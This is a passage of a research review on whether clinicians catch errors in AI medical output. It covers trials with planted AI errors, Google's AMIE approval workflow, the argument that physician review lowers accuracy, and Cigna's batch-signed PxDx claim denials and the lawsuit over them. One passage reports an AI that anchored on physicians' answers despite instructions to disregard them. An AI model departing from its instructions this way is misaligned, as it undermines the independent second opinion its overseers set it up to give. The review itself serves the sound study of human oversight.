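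Experience seems to help clinicians catch AI errors, but not reliably. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians four real case records each, two with AI support and two without. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time and trainees 0% of the time. The published percentages imply that these figures are based on only six decisions by the trained clinicians and four by the trainees. Overall, the clinicians were right in 57% of cases with the AI and 67% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

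### Automation bias, or just wrong information?

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a randomised trial to test whether physicians trained in AI are still misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

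Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants' leading diagnoses were also less accurate in the group given planted errors, averaging 76.1% compared with 90.5% in the other group.

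These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three cases, the loss in those cases was about twice the reported average. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The researchers attributed the loss to automation bias, but the trial may have shown only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician who gets a wrong diagnosis from a colleague or a textbook may also do worse.

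The trial cannot show whether physicians' performance fell further because the wrong advice came from a machine, since both groups received advice from ChatGPT. Testing this would require another group that received the same wrong diagnoses, in the same words, attributed to a human expert. A larger fall with the ChatGPT label would suggest a bias towards machines, while an equal fall would mean that the automated source added nothing. A further group with no advice would show how far wrong advice lowers physicians' performance below their unaided level.

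In an older experiment with a similar design, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two of each participant's eight cases. The researchers told participants, at random, that the advice came from an AI system or from an experienced radiologist.

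Wrong advice made both groups of physicians much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. This suggests that wrong information reduces accuracy whatever its source, though a non-significant result does not prove that the two labels had the same effect. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis given in advance anchors physicians, who then look for features that fit it. Their experiment also lacked a group that received no advice, so it cannot show how the physicians would have done alone.

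Part of the disagreement is over what "automation bias" means. The physicians in Qazi's trial may well have shown it if the term means following automated output despite contrary evidence, but neither experiment found it in the sense of following a machine more readily than a person. Wrong output gets past the reviewer in either case, but the distinction affects the choice of remedy. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias. If the problem is that reviewers anchor on advice, a warning about machines may do less than having them form a view before seeing any.

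Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves. An AI system can show them its answer first, on every case. An experiment with matched advice removes this difference. In practice, clinicians may see far more wrong advice from an AI system than from colleagues, even if each piece does the same harm.

Individuals also differed widely in the X-ray experiment. Some 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis every time their advice was wrong, and another 28% were right every time. Among the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%. Each person received only two wrong pieces of advice, so chance explains some of this spread. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled.

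### Drafts that a physician edits and sends

In the experiment closest to real sign-off of an AI's work, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to handle patients' messages, rather than diagnose written cases with optional advice. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, each physician received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

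On average, the 20 physicians missed the error in two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, meaning that they sent the reply with the error still in it, even if they had changed something else. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four.

The low catch rate in the arithmetic above comes from this experiment, which deserves more weight than the others because its task is so close to the real one. The errors were in ordinary text, and the physician had to notice them without a competing diagnosis for comparison. Sending the draft unchanged took the least effort. Despite the low catch rate, 90% of participants called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use, so their approval is weak evidence of how well they were checking.

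The experiment was small, and four errors are too few to show which kinds physicians miss. It also had no comparison group of physicians writing replies from scratch. Physicians make mistakes in their own messages too, so the experiment measures how often they catch errors in AI drafts, but not whether patients would have received worse information than they would without AI.

### Dermatologists who mostly ignored the AI

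Clinicians do not follow the AI in every experiment. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions (*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*). The dermatologists first rated each lesion from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw a simulated AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 images.

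When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists abandoned a correct first judgement in 82 of 569 cases (14%). When the AI was right and they were wrong, they corrected themselves in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). They mostly kept their first answer, and overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

Later papers seem to disagree about this experiment. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) correctly describes dermatologists who relied little on the AI. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which the AI had a huge influence.

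There are two studies, each with 223 participants. In the one Liu and colleagues cite, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), physicians and nurses judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound had softened from moisture. Correct recommendations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by ten, and wrong ones reduced accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe the tenfold rise in odds as a tenfold rise in probability, which is different. Multiplying the odds by ten would take someone who is right half the time to about 91%. Overall, introducing the AI had no clear effect on accuracy.

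The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Küper's participants were specialists working in their own field. They also knew the AI's accuracy, whereas *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking's earlier paper on the wound task, reports that participants were not warned that recommendations could be wrong. The dermatologists also had to record a judgement on each image just before they saw the AI's rating, but at an approval gate clinicians usually see the AI's draft first.

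The dermatologists would make a poor approval gate despite their independence from the AI, because they often didn't know the right answer themselves. In Küper and colleagues' counts, their final answer was right in 490 (44%) of the 1,115 judgements in which the AI was wrong. Most of the rest were not cases of automation bias, because the dermatologist had been wrong before seeing the AI's rating, which then matched theirs or at least gave them no reason to reconsider.

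More wrong final answers came when the AI was right than when it was wrong. When the AI was right, the final answer was wrong in 1,251 of 4,237 judgements, or 30%. Overall, the AI alone would have been wrong 21% of the time, while the dermatologists with the AI were wrong 35% of the time. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the dermatologists' error rate, because the researchers counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong. In a clinic, an uncertain dermatologist might take a biopsy, which is safer than confidently calling a melanoma benign.

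Other research also suggests that clinicians do worse when they ignore good AI advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, a preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and clinicians lose more by ignoring good advice from a stronger model.

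### Accepting advice without trusting it

In a pilot study with 59 registered nurses and nine physicians, Choudhury and colleagues came close to testing whether clinicians can sense which AI outputs are wrong. If they can, a hospital might only need to encourage them to act on their doubts. Each participant read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and rated how much they trusted it. The researchers had made 11 of the recommendations wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points.

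Clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), although they trusted them less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. Choudhury and colleagues caution that this does not show that individuals recognised an error and accepted it anyway. The lower average trust could come mostly from clinicians who rejected the recommendation.

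In the X-ray experiment, radiologists' behaviour also differed from their opinions. They rated advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but followed it just as much. The physicians in Biro's study missed errors in drafts they trusted, and Choudhury's participants let half the errors through despite their doubts. A hospital can therefore learn little about what clinicians will approve by surveying their trust in an AI system.

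The participants also rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations, or 16%. That figure includes 26 cases in which no answer was recorded, all in a group with a 45-second limit. Without them it falls to 13%. By the break-even formula above, reviewers with these rates would reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth to a quarter of the time. In the pilot the AI was wrong 52% of the time, so the review prevented more errors than it caused. A product that hospitals would buy should be wrong far less often.

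The sample limits how far the result applies. Participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody independently verified that they were nurses or physicians. Most nurses' jobs don't involve diagnosing and prescribing from a short case description, though nurses do much of the checking in a hospital. Only nine participants were physicians, so the pilot provides little evidence about the people who would sign off an AI's prescriptions.

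### Why the clinic may differ from the experiment

All of these experiments showed participants many more errors than a usable clinical product should make.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong outputs | What the results compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | Wrong and right suggestions |
| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | 265 physicians | 2 of 8 | Wrong and right advice, labelled as AI or human |
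| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 | Altered and unaltered ChatGPT advice |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 | No comparison group |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 | Judgements before and after AI advice |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | 11 of 21 | Wrong and right recommendations |

Researchers plant this many errors because if an AI were wrong once in 100 cases, each participant would have to review hundreds of cases to produce meaningful results. But if the prevalence effect described earlier also applies to approving AI output, catch rates in daily use could be lower than in these experiments.

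Time pressure probably works in the same direction. The physicians in Qazi's study had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. A physician with a full inbox may spend a few seconds on a drafted reply, between interruptions and after dozens of drafts that needed no changes.

Other features of the experiments could make clinicians look worse than they are. No patient could come to harm, so participants had less reason to be careful. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that a web-based task poorly captures the risk in a real decision. Clinicians working from a written case also cannot catch errors by examining the patient, ringing the ward or recalling earlier visits, and no pharmacist or patient can question the result afterwards.

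The errors in these experiments may be unrealistic. Dratsch's and Küper's experiments used simulated AI, and Küper and colleagues chose at random which images the AI would get wrong, regardless of difficulty. Real systems may fail on the same cases that clinicians find hard, which would make their errors harder to catch. But researchers can also plant subtle errors that a good system would seldom make. A catch rate measured on one set of planted errors does not apply to a product that makes different errors.

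An accept-or-reject button also simplifies what clinicians do. Choudhury and colleagues cite earlier research in which intensive care clinicians often followed part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part, or waited. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians. A physician may be right to delay a doubtful prescription until the patient calls back, but a forced choice has no option for recording that decision.

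None of these experiments measured harm to patients. Sánchez also classes simulated reading experiments as a signal to investigate, not a demonstrated effect, because they are open to confounding. The same review describes a trial in actual screening, MASAI, which randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden to breast screening with AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support.

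The MASAI result is compatible with Dratsch's, because radiologists may repeat an AI's mistakes and still find more cancers with it if it is right often enough. MASAI measured the combined performance of the AI and its readers at the system's actual error rate. It is therefore better evidence of benefit to patients than Dratsch's study, but weaker evidence about the approval gate, because a good overall result could come from an accurate AI, vigilant radiologists, or both.

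## Experiments that change how clinicians review AI output

Clinicians who review AI output in the usual way miss many of its errors, so researchers have tried changing the review, for example by adding warnings, explaining the AI's reasoning or having the clinician judge the case first. These changes can raise clinicians' overall accuracy by leading them to reject more wrong outputs or accept more right ones. Only rejecting more wrong outputs raises the catch rate, but several of the trials below measured overall accuracy, which combines both effects.

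### A traffic light beside the recommendation

Qazi's group tested a remedy after finding that planted errors misled AI-trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The recommendations for three cases contained serious planted errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three AI models of different families.

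The physicians with the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). As in the group's earlier trial, that average covers all six cases, so the gain in the three faulty ones could have been about 15 points. But a reassuring light on a sound case may also have persuaded physicians to accept good advice, so the result does not give a catch rate. It also doesn't show whether the lights slowed physicians down or changed how often they overrode good advice.

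The traffic light is in effect a second review by three AI models, and it helps only when those models detect the error. They may detect errors that a researcher planted more easily than errors that AI models tend to make themselves. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, for example, every AI reviewer missed the same seven omissions. If all the models share an error, a green light could make a physician less careful than having no light would.

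Qazi and colleagues planted errors to measure physicians' performance. Yin and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues instead recommend planting errors in everyday work to keep reviewers alert. None of the trials described here tested this. A test would need to compare reviewers who regularly see planted errors with reviewers who don't, and count how many of the AI's own errors each group catches.

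### Telling physicians who is responsible

Laws that require a named clinician to decide on insurance denials rest partly on the idea that people take more care when they are responsible. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested a version of that idea on 96 licensed physicians recruited through a Chinese online platform. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. Physicians could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the model's. Each of the four groups of 24 physicians received a different statement about responsibility.

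| Group | What physicians were told | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full | The physician is responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal | The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | A reminder of responsibility appears when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

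Making physicians fully responsible had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the confidence interval includes changes of about nine points in either direction. Accuracy was lower with shared responsibility, but chance could explain this. The timed reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group.

The gain probably came more from accepting correct AI advice than from catching AI errors. All four groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's diagnosis, and physicians in the dynamic group changed their answers afterward more often than the control group. They could correct a wrong first answer only by revising it, so many of them must have accepted correct advice. Physicians in the equal group also revised more often but ended up less accurate, which suggests that the reminder helped physicians choose which answers to change.

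Liu and Wu measured perceived effort rather than time, and physicians who received the reminders reported a lighter mental load. However, the reminders did not catch mistakes that the physician and the AI both made, because the software moved straight on to the next case. At an approval gate where the physician sees the AI's draft first, the physician may not form a separate judgement to compare with it. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians might start to ignore the reminders over time.

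### Judging the case before or after the AI

If clinicians anchor on AI advice, it seems sensible to have them judge the case before they see any. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders, AI first and physician first, with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before answering. The other answered first, using only conventional resources such as medical websites, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could revise. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

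Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they saw the AI output second and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. Physicians who saw the AI output first did score about nine points higher, a statistically significant difference, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most directly affect a patient.

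This does not show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI alone averaged 87%, so we would expect physicians to score higher when it had more influence on their answers. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's output, so their scores do not show which order better protects patients when the AI is wrong. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view and fell in 12. In those 12 cases, the physicians had moved away from better answers of their own, so these were not false overrides.

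Answering first took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631, a difference that chance could explain. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant. An extra minute and a half matters little in a case that takes more than ten minutes, but it would add a lot to the review of a routine message.

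The AI also anchored on the physicians, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to disregard their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore withhold the physician's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

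### Showing the AI's reasoning

Under the FDA's guidance, clinicians can independently review a recommendation only if they have access to its basis. In 2022 and 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations keep a faulty model from misleading clinicians. According to The Hospitalist, physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians were randomly assigned to receive AI predictions with explanations (226 clinicians) or without them (231).

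Some of the models were deliberately biased, and their explanations showed this by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models seriously reduced clinicians' accuracy, and the explanations did not help them recover. Clinicians either did not notice this evidence of bias or did not understand it.

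Newer work on image explanations is not much more encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the AI raised accuracy to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

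Explanations in words may work differently because a reader can check each step. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either unaided or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. They left GPT-4's real errors in place. The ranges in the table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

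| Output shown | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Rejected the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% | 10–19% |
| A list of five diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% | 12–25% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% | 6–9% |

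Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the AI's errors. It did help compared with the list, which may have led radiologists to stop looking for a sixth possibility. But radiologists rejected about the same share of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only the bare diagnosis. Compared with the bare diagnosis, the reasoning mainly led them to accept more correct diagnoses, so they wrongly overrode the AI less often. The AI was also right slightly more often when asked to reason step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning brought no significant benefit.

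Radiologists who reject a wrong diagnosis may also fail to find the right one. In 100 cases with step-by-step reasoning, the AI would be wrong in 20, and the radiologists would reject about 14 of those diagnoses, along with five to seven of the AI's 80 correct ones. That would leave them with 73 to 75 correct diagnoses, plus any they reached after rejecting a wrong one. Because the AI alone outperformed every group of radiologists, at most about half of the 14 rejections can have led to a correct diagnosis. The earlier arithmetic assumed that a reviewer who catches an error also fixes it, which seems too generous for hard diagnostic cases.

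### AI takes the history, a physician approves later

Google has tested a gate in which the physician does not need to be present when the AI talks to the patient. Its research system AMIE holds diagnostic conversations by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that asks about symptoms and history but is not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or personal advice. It then writes a medical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and plan. A physician later reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

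The researchers used 60 scenarios played by patient actors. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians took histories and wrote drafts under the same restrictions. The 20 reviewing physicians did not know whether a person or the AI had done the work. Other physicians then rated the drafts before and after editing.

Reviewing the AI's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the AI's drafts than on the clinicians' drafts, probably because the AI wrote more. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) reports that reviewers found the work mentally demanding. Physicians therefore saved time by handing over the conversation, not because the review was easier.

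Edits to the AI's drafts improved the quality of the diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Edits improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios when early-career physicians had written the drafts, and in 10 when nurse practitioners and physician assistants had. By an automated count, the AI's leading diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the early-career physicians and 63% for the other clinicians. These results fit the break-even formula, under which review helps weak drafts more than strong ones. Vedadi and colleagues note that regression towards the mean could produce the same pattern, since a very good draft has more room to get worse.

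The ratings do not cover everything the reviewers did. Reviewers consistently corrected details that the AI had invented or misremembered, and their edits tended to improve its follow-up recommendations. They had no training in this kind of review, and some of their edits served other purposes, such as making a note suitable for billing. In interviews, they said they wanted more ways to contact the patient. The study did not compare approval after the conversation with approval during it, so it does not show whether the delay changes the share of errors reviewers catch.

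### The argument that physician review lowers accuracy

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues took results of this kind much further in a JAMA essay published in August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, when taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some areas of medicine by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

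epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) sets out the argument that once AI consistently outperforms people, those who try to correct it will probably make its results worse. At that stage, the AI's error rate is below the break-even point described earlier, and false overrides outweigh catches. The evidence includes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that working together improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. The essay also cites research in which people distrusted advice from algorithms, most strongly when they were experts.

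Some of the essay's most striking figures compare AI with unaided physicians, so they do not test physician review. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 16% for physicians on a subset of them. In 159 simulated consultations, AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. A physician who does worse than the AI overall can still catch some of its errors if the two tend to fail on different cases.

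The better test is to compare AI alone with AI plus a physician, and this comparison gives the essay's argument real support. In the GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier, physicians who used the model scored 16 points below the model alone. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and their physicians came within two to five points of the AI, which was not a statistically significant difference. The loss from adding a physician therefore depends heavily on how the two work together. But physicians did not improve on the AI in either trial, nor did Spitzer's radiologists, and the reviewers in Google's study worsened the AI's diagnoses more often than they improved them. The AI models in these experiments are also old now, and more accurate ones leave less for a physician to fix.

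Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they think physicians and AI still work best together. epocrates notes that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, one as chief executive of an AI clinic company and the other as an investor in that company and in OpenAI. Those interests are a reason to check the selection of studies, but they do not explain the results of trials that other people ran.

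Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations. A written case usually supplies the facts that matter, whereas a clinician often has to discover them. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* describes a study in which each of 21 AI models failed more than 80% of the time when asked for a list of possible diagnoses. Any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure. In Google's study, by contrast, the AI did better than clinicians at history-taking. It covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, while the clinicians covered 40% to 52%. The patients in that study were actors who typed their answers, and nobody could examine them.

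Missing information justifies physician review only if the physician can get it, for example by asking the man with migraines whether he wheezes.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" because this is health care for people. epocrates points out that payment, regulation and liability in the United States also assume a supervising human. These are reasons to hold someone accountable for the AI's decisions, but they do not show that approving each decision makes patients safer. In Liu and Wu's trial, making physicians fully responsible did not measurably improve their diagnoses. A hospital or manufacturer could also be held liable without a physician reviewing every case.

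Average scores hide rare severe errors, and a few hundred cases are too few to rule them out. Even with no dangerous error in 377 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8%, or eight a week in a clinic that issues 1,000 prescriptions a week. In one of Google's scenarios, the AI left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Correcting an omission like that could help a patient more than several small losses in diagnostic quality would hurt. But these experiments are too small to show how often physicians would catch such errors.

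Choosing the recommended treatment also does not necessarily make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the essay, Ranji urges caution based on medicine's long record of quality improvement. The essay's prescribing result, for instance, measures whether treatment was appropriate, not whether patients recovered.

Escalation, in which physicians read only the cases the AI is unsure about, is an alternative to both full autonomy and approval of every case. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study of chest X-rays for a severe form of lung failure, found that the AI was more accurate on easier images and physicians on difficult ones. When the AI read every image first and passed the uncertain ones to physicians, the combination outperformed both the AI alone and the physicians alone. Under this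 arrangement, physicians don't see the AI's confident answers, so they can't wrongly override them or catch the mistakes among them.

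## Records of sign-off in insurance, messaging and clinical notes

Insurers, hospitals and clinics keep records of how reviewers behave when no researcher is watching. Insurers log how many decisions each physician signs, medical record software logs how long a message stays open, and lawsuits make public documents that companies would not publish themselves. Unlike the experiments, these records seldom establish which outputs were wrong, so they are better evidence of how people review than of what the review catches.

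### How Cigna's physicians signed denials in batches

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a system that the US insurer Cigna uses to check bills for common tests and treatments. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described it in March 2023 from internal documents and interviews with former staff. A doctor sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis, and software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for that procedure. If so, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes in a batch to a medical director, a physician employed by Cigna, who signs the denial on the grounds that the procedure was not medically necessary.

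According to the documents, Cigna's physicians denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Former Cigna physicians said they signed without seeing patient records, and one recalled that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled.

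Reviewing 300,000 cases takes 100 hours of physician time at 1.2 seconds each and 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A physician working 40 hours a week works about 350 hours in two months, so over that period the faster review needs less than a third of one physician's time and the slower one needs about 70 physicians. A regulator could do this calculation for any insurer from its number of denials and its number of reviewers, without seeing any files.

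Speed also made small claims worth denying. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that Cigna had been paying many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. Former executives said an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a physician's review, could cost up to a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review could cost.

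### What Cigna disputes

Cigna says the press has "grossly mischaracterized" PxDx, HealthLeaders reported. By its own account, Cigna uses the process for about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94% of those claims automatically, and denies fewer than 1% of all its claims this way. The check happens after treatment, so it does not prevent patients from being treated. A doctor can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a different diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for the unpaid amount.

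Cigna also disputes the description of the review. It says a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says medical directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and "other basic information" before approving a denial.

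That list does not mention the patient's medical record. If the only question is whether a code appears on a list, software can answer it more reliably than a physician, and the signature adds almost nothing. A physician could add something by judging whether this patient needed the test for a reason the code did not capture, but that requires the record.

ProPublica describes the case of Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain. His doctor ordered a vitamin D test, which found a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, a second Cigna physician upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which could hardly have been documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read van Terheyden's record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second physician evidently knew something about van Terheyden's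 history and still upheld the denial, so more time and information do not guarantee a better review.

PxDx does not use machine learning. Cigna (2023) describes it as software that is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The claim that it is not an algorithm is hard to accept, because a fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

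The case is still relevant to approval gates for AI, because a physician who signs 50 outputs at once examines none of them closely, whether or not AI produced them. Fixed rules should also be easier to review than a machine-learning model's output, since a reviewer can learn exactly where a list of codes goes wrong. But the 1.2-second figure cannot be used to estimate how quickly clinicians approve AI drafts in general. Cigna's physicians worked for the organisation that saved money on each denial, whereas a doctor who signs a prescription usually knows the patient and may have to deal with the consequences. The known harm from PxDx is also mainly financial, and the records do not show whether any patient's health suffered.

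### What the court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (31 March 2025) let part of the case proceed. The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its physicians used the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd found that reading the plan to let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language.

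The judge also let a claim proceed under the California rule that only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that physicians who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. Other courts could apply this reasoning to the newer state laws on coverage denials. But at this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long Cigna's physicians spent on each claim.

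Cigna won other points. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, from the remaining legal claims after finding that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims.

Most of the evidence that could settle the factual dispute is not public. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million members. Under the schedule that both sides proposed in August, Cigna's reply is due on 11 January 2027.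 A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### nH Predict and what appeals reveal

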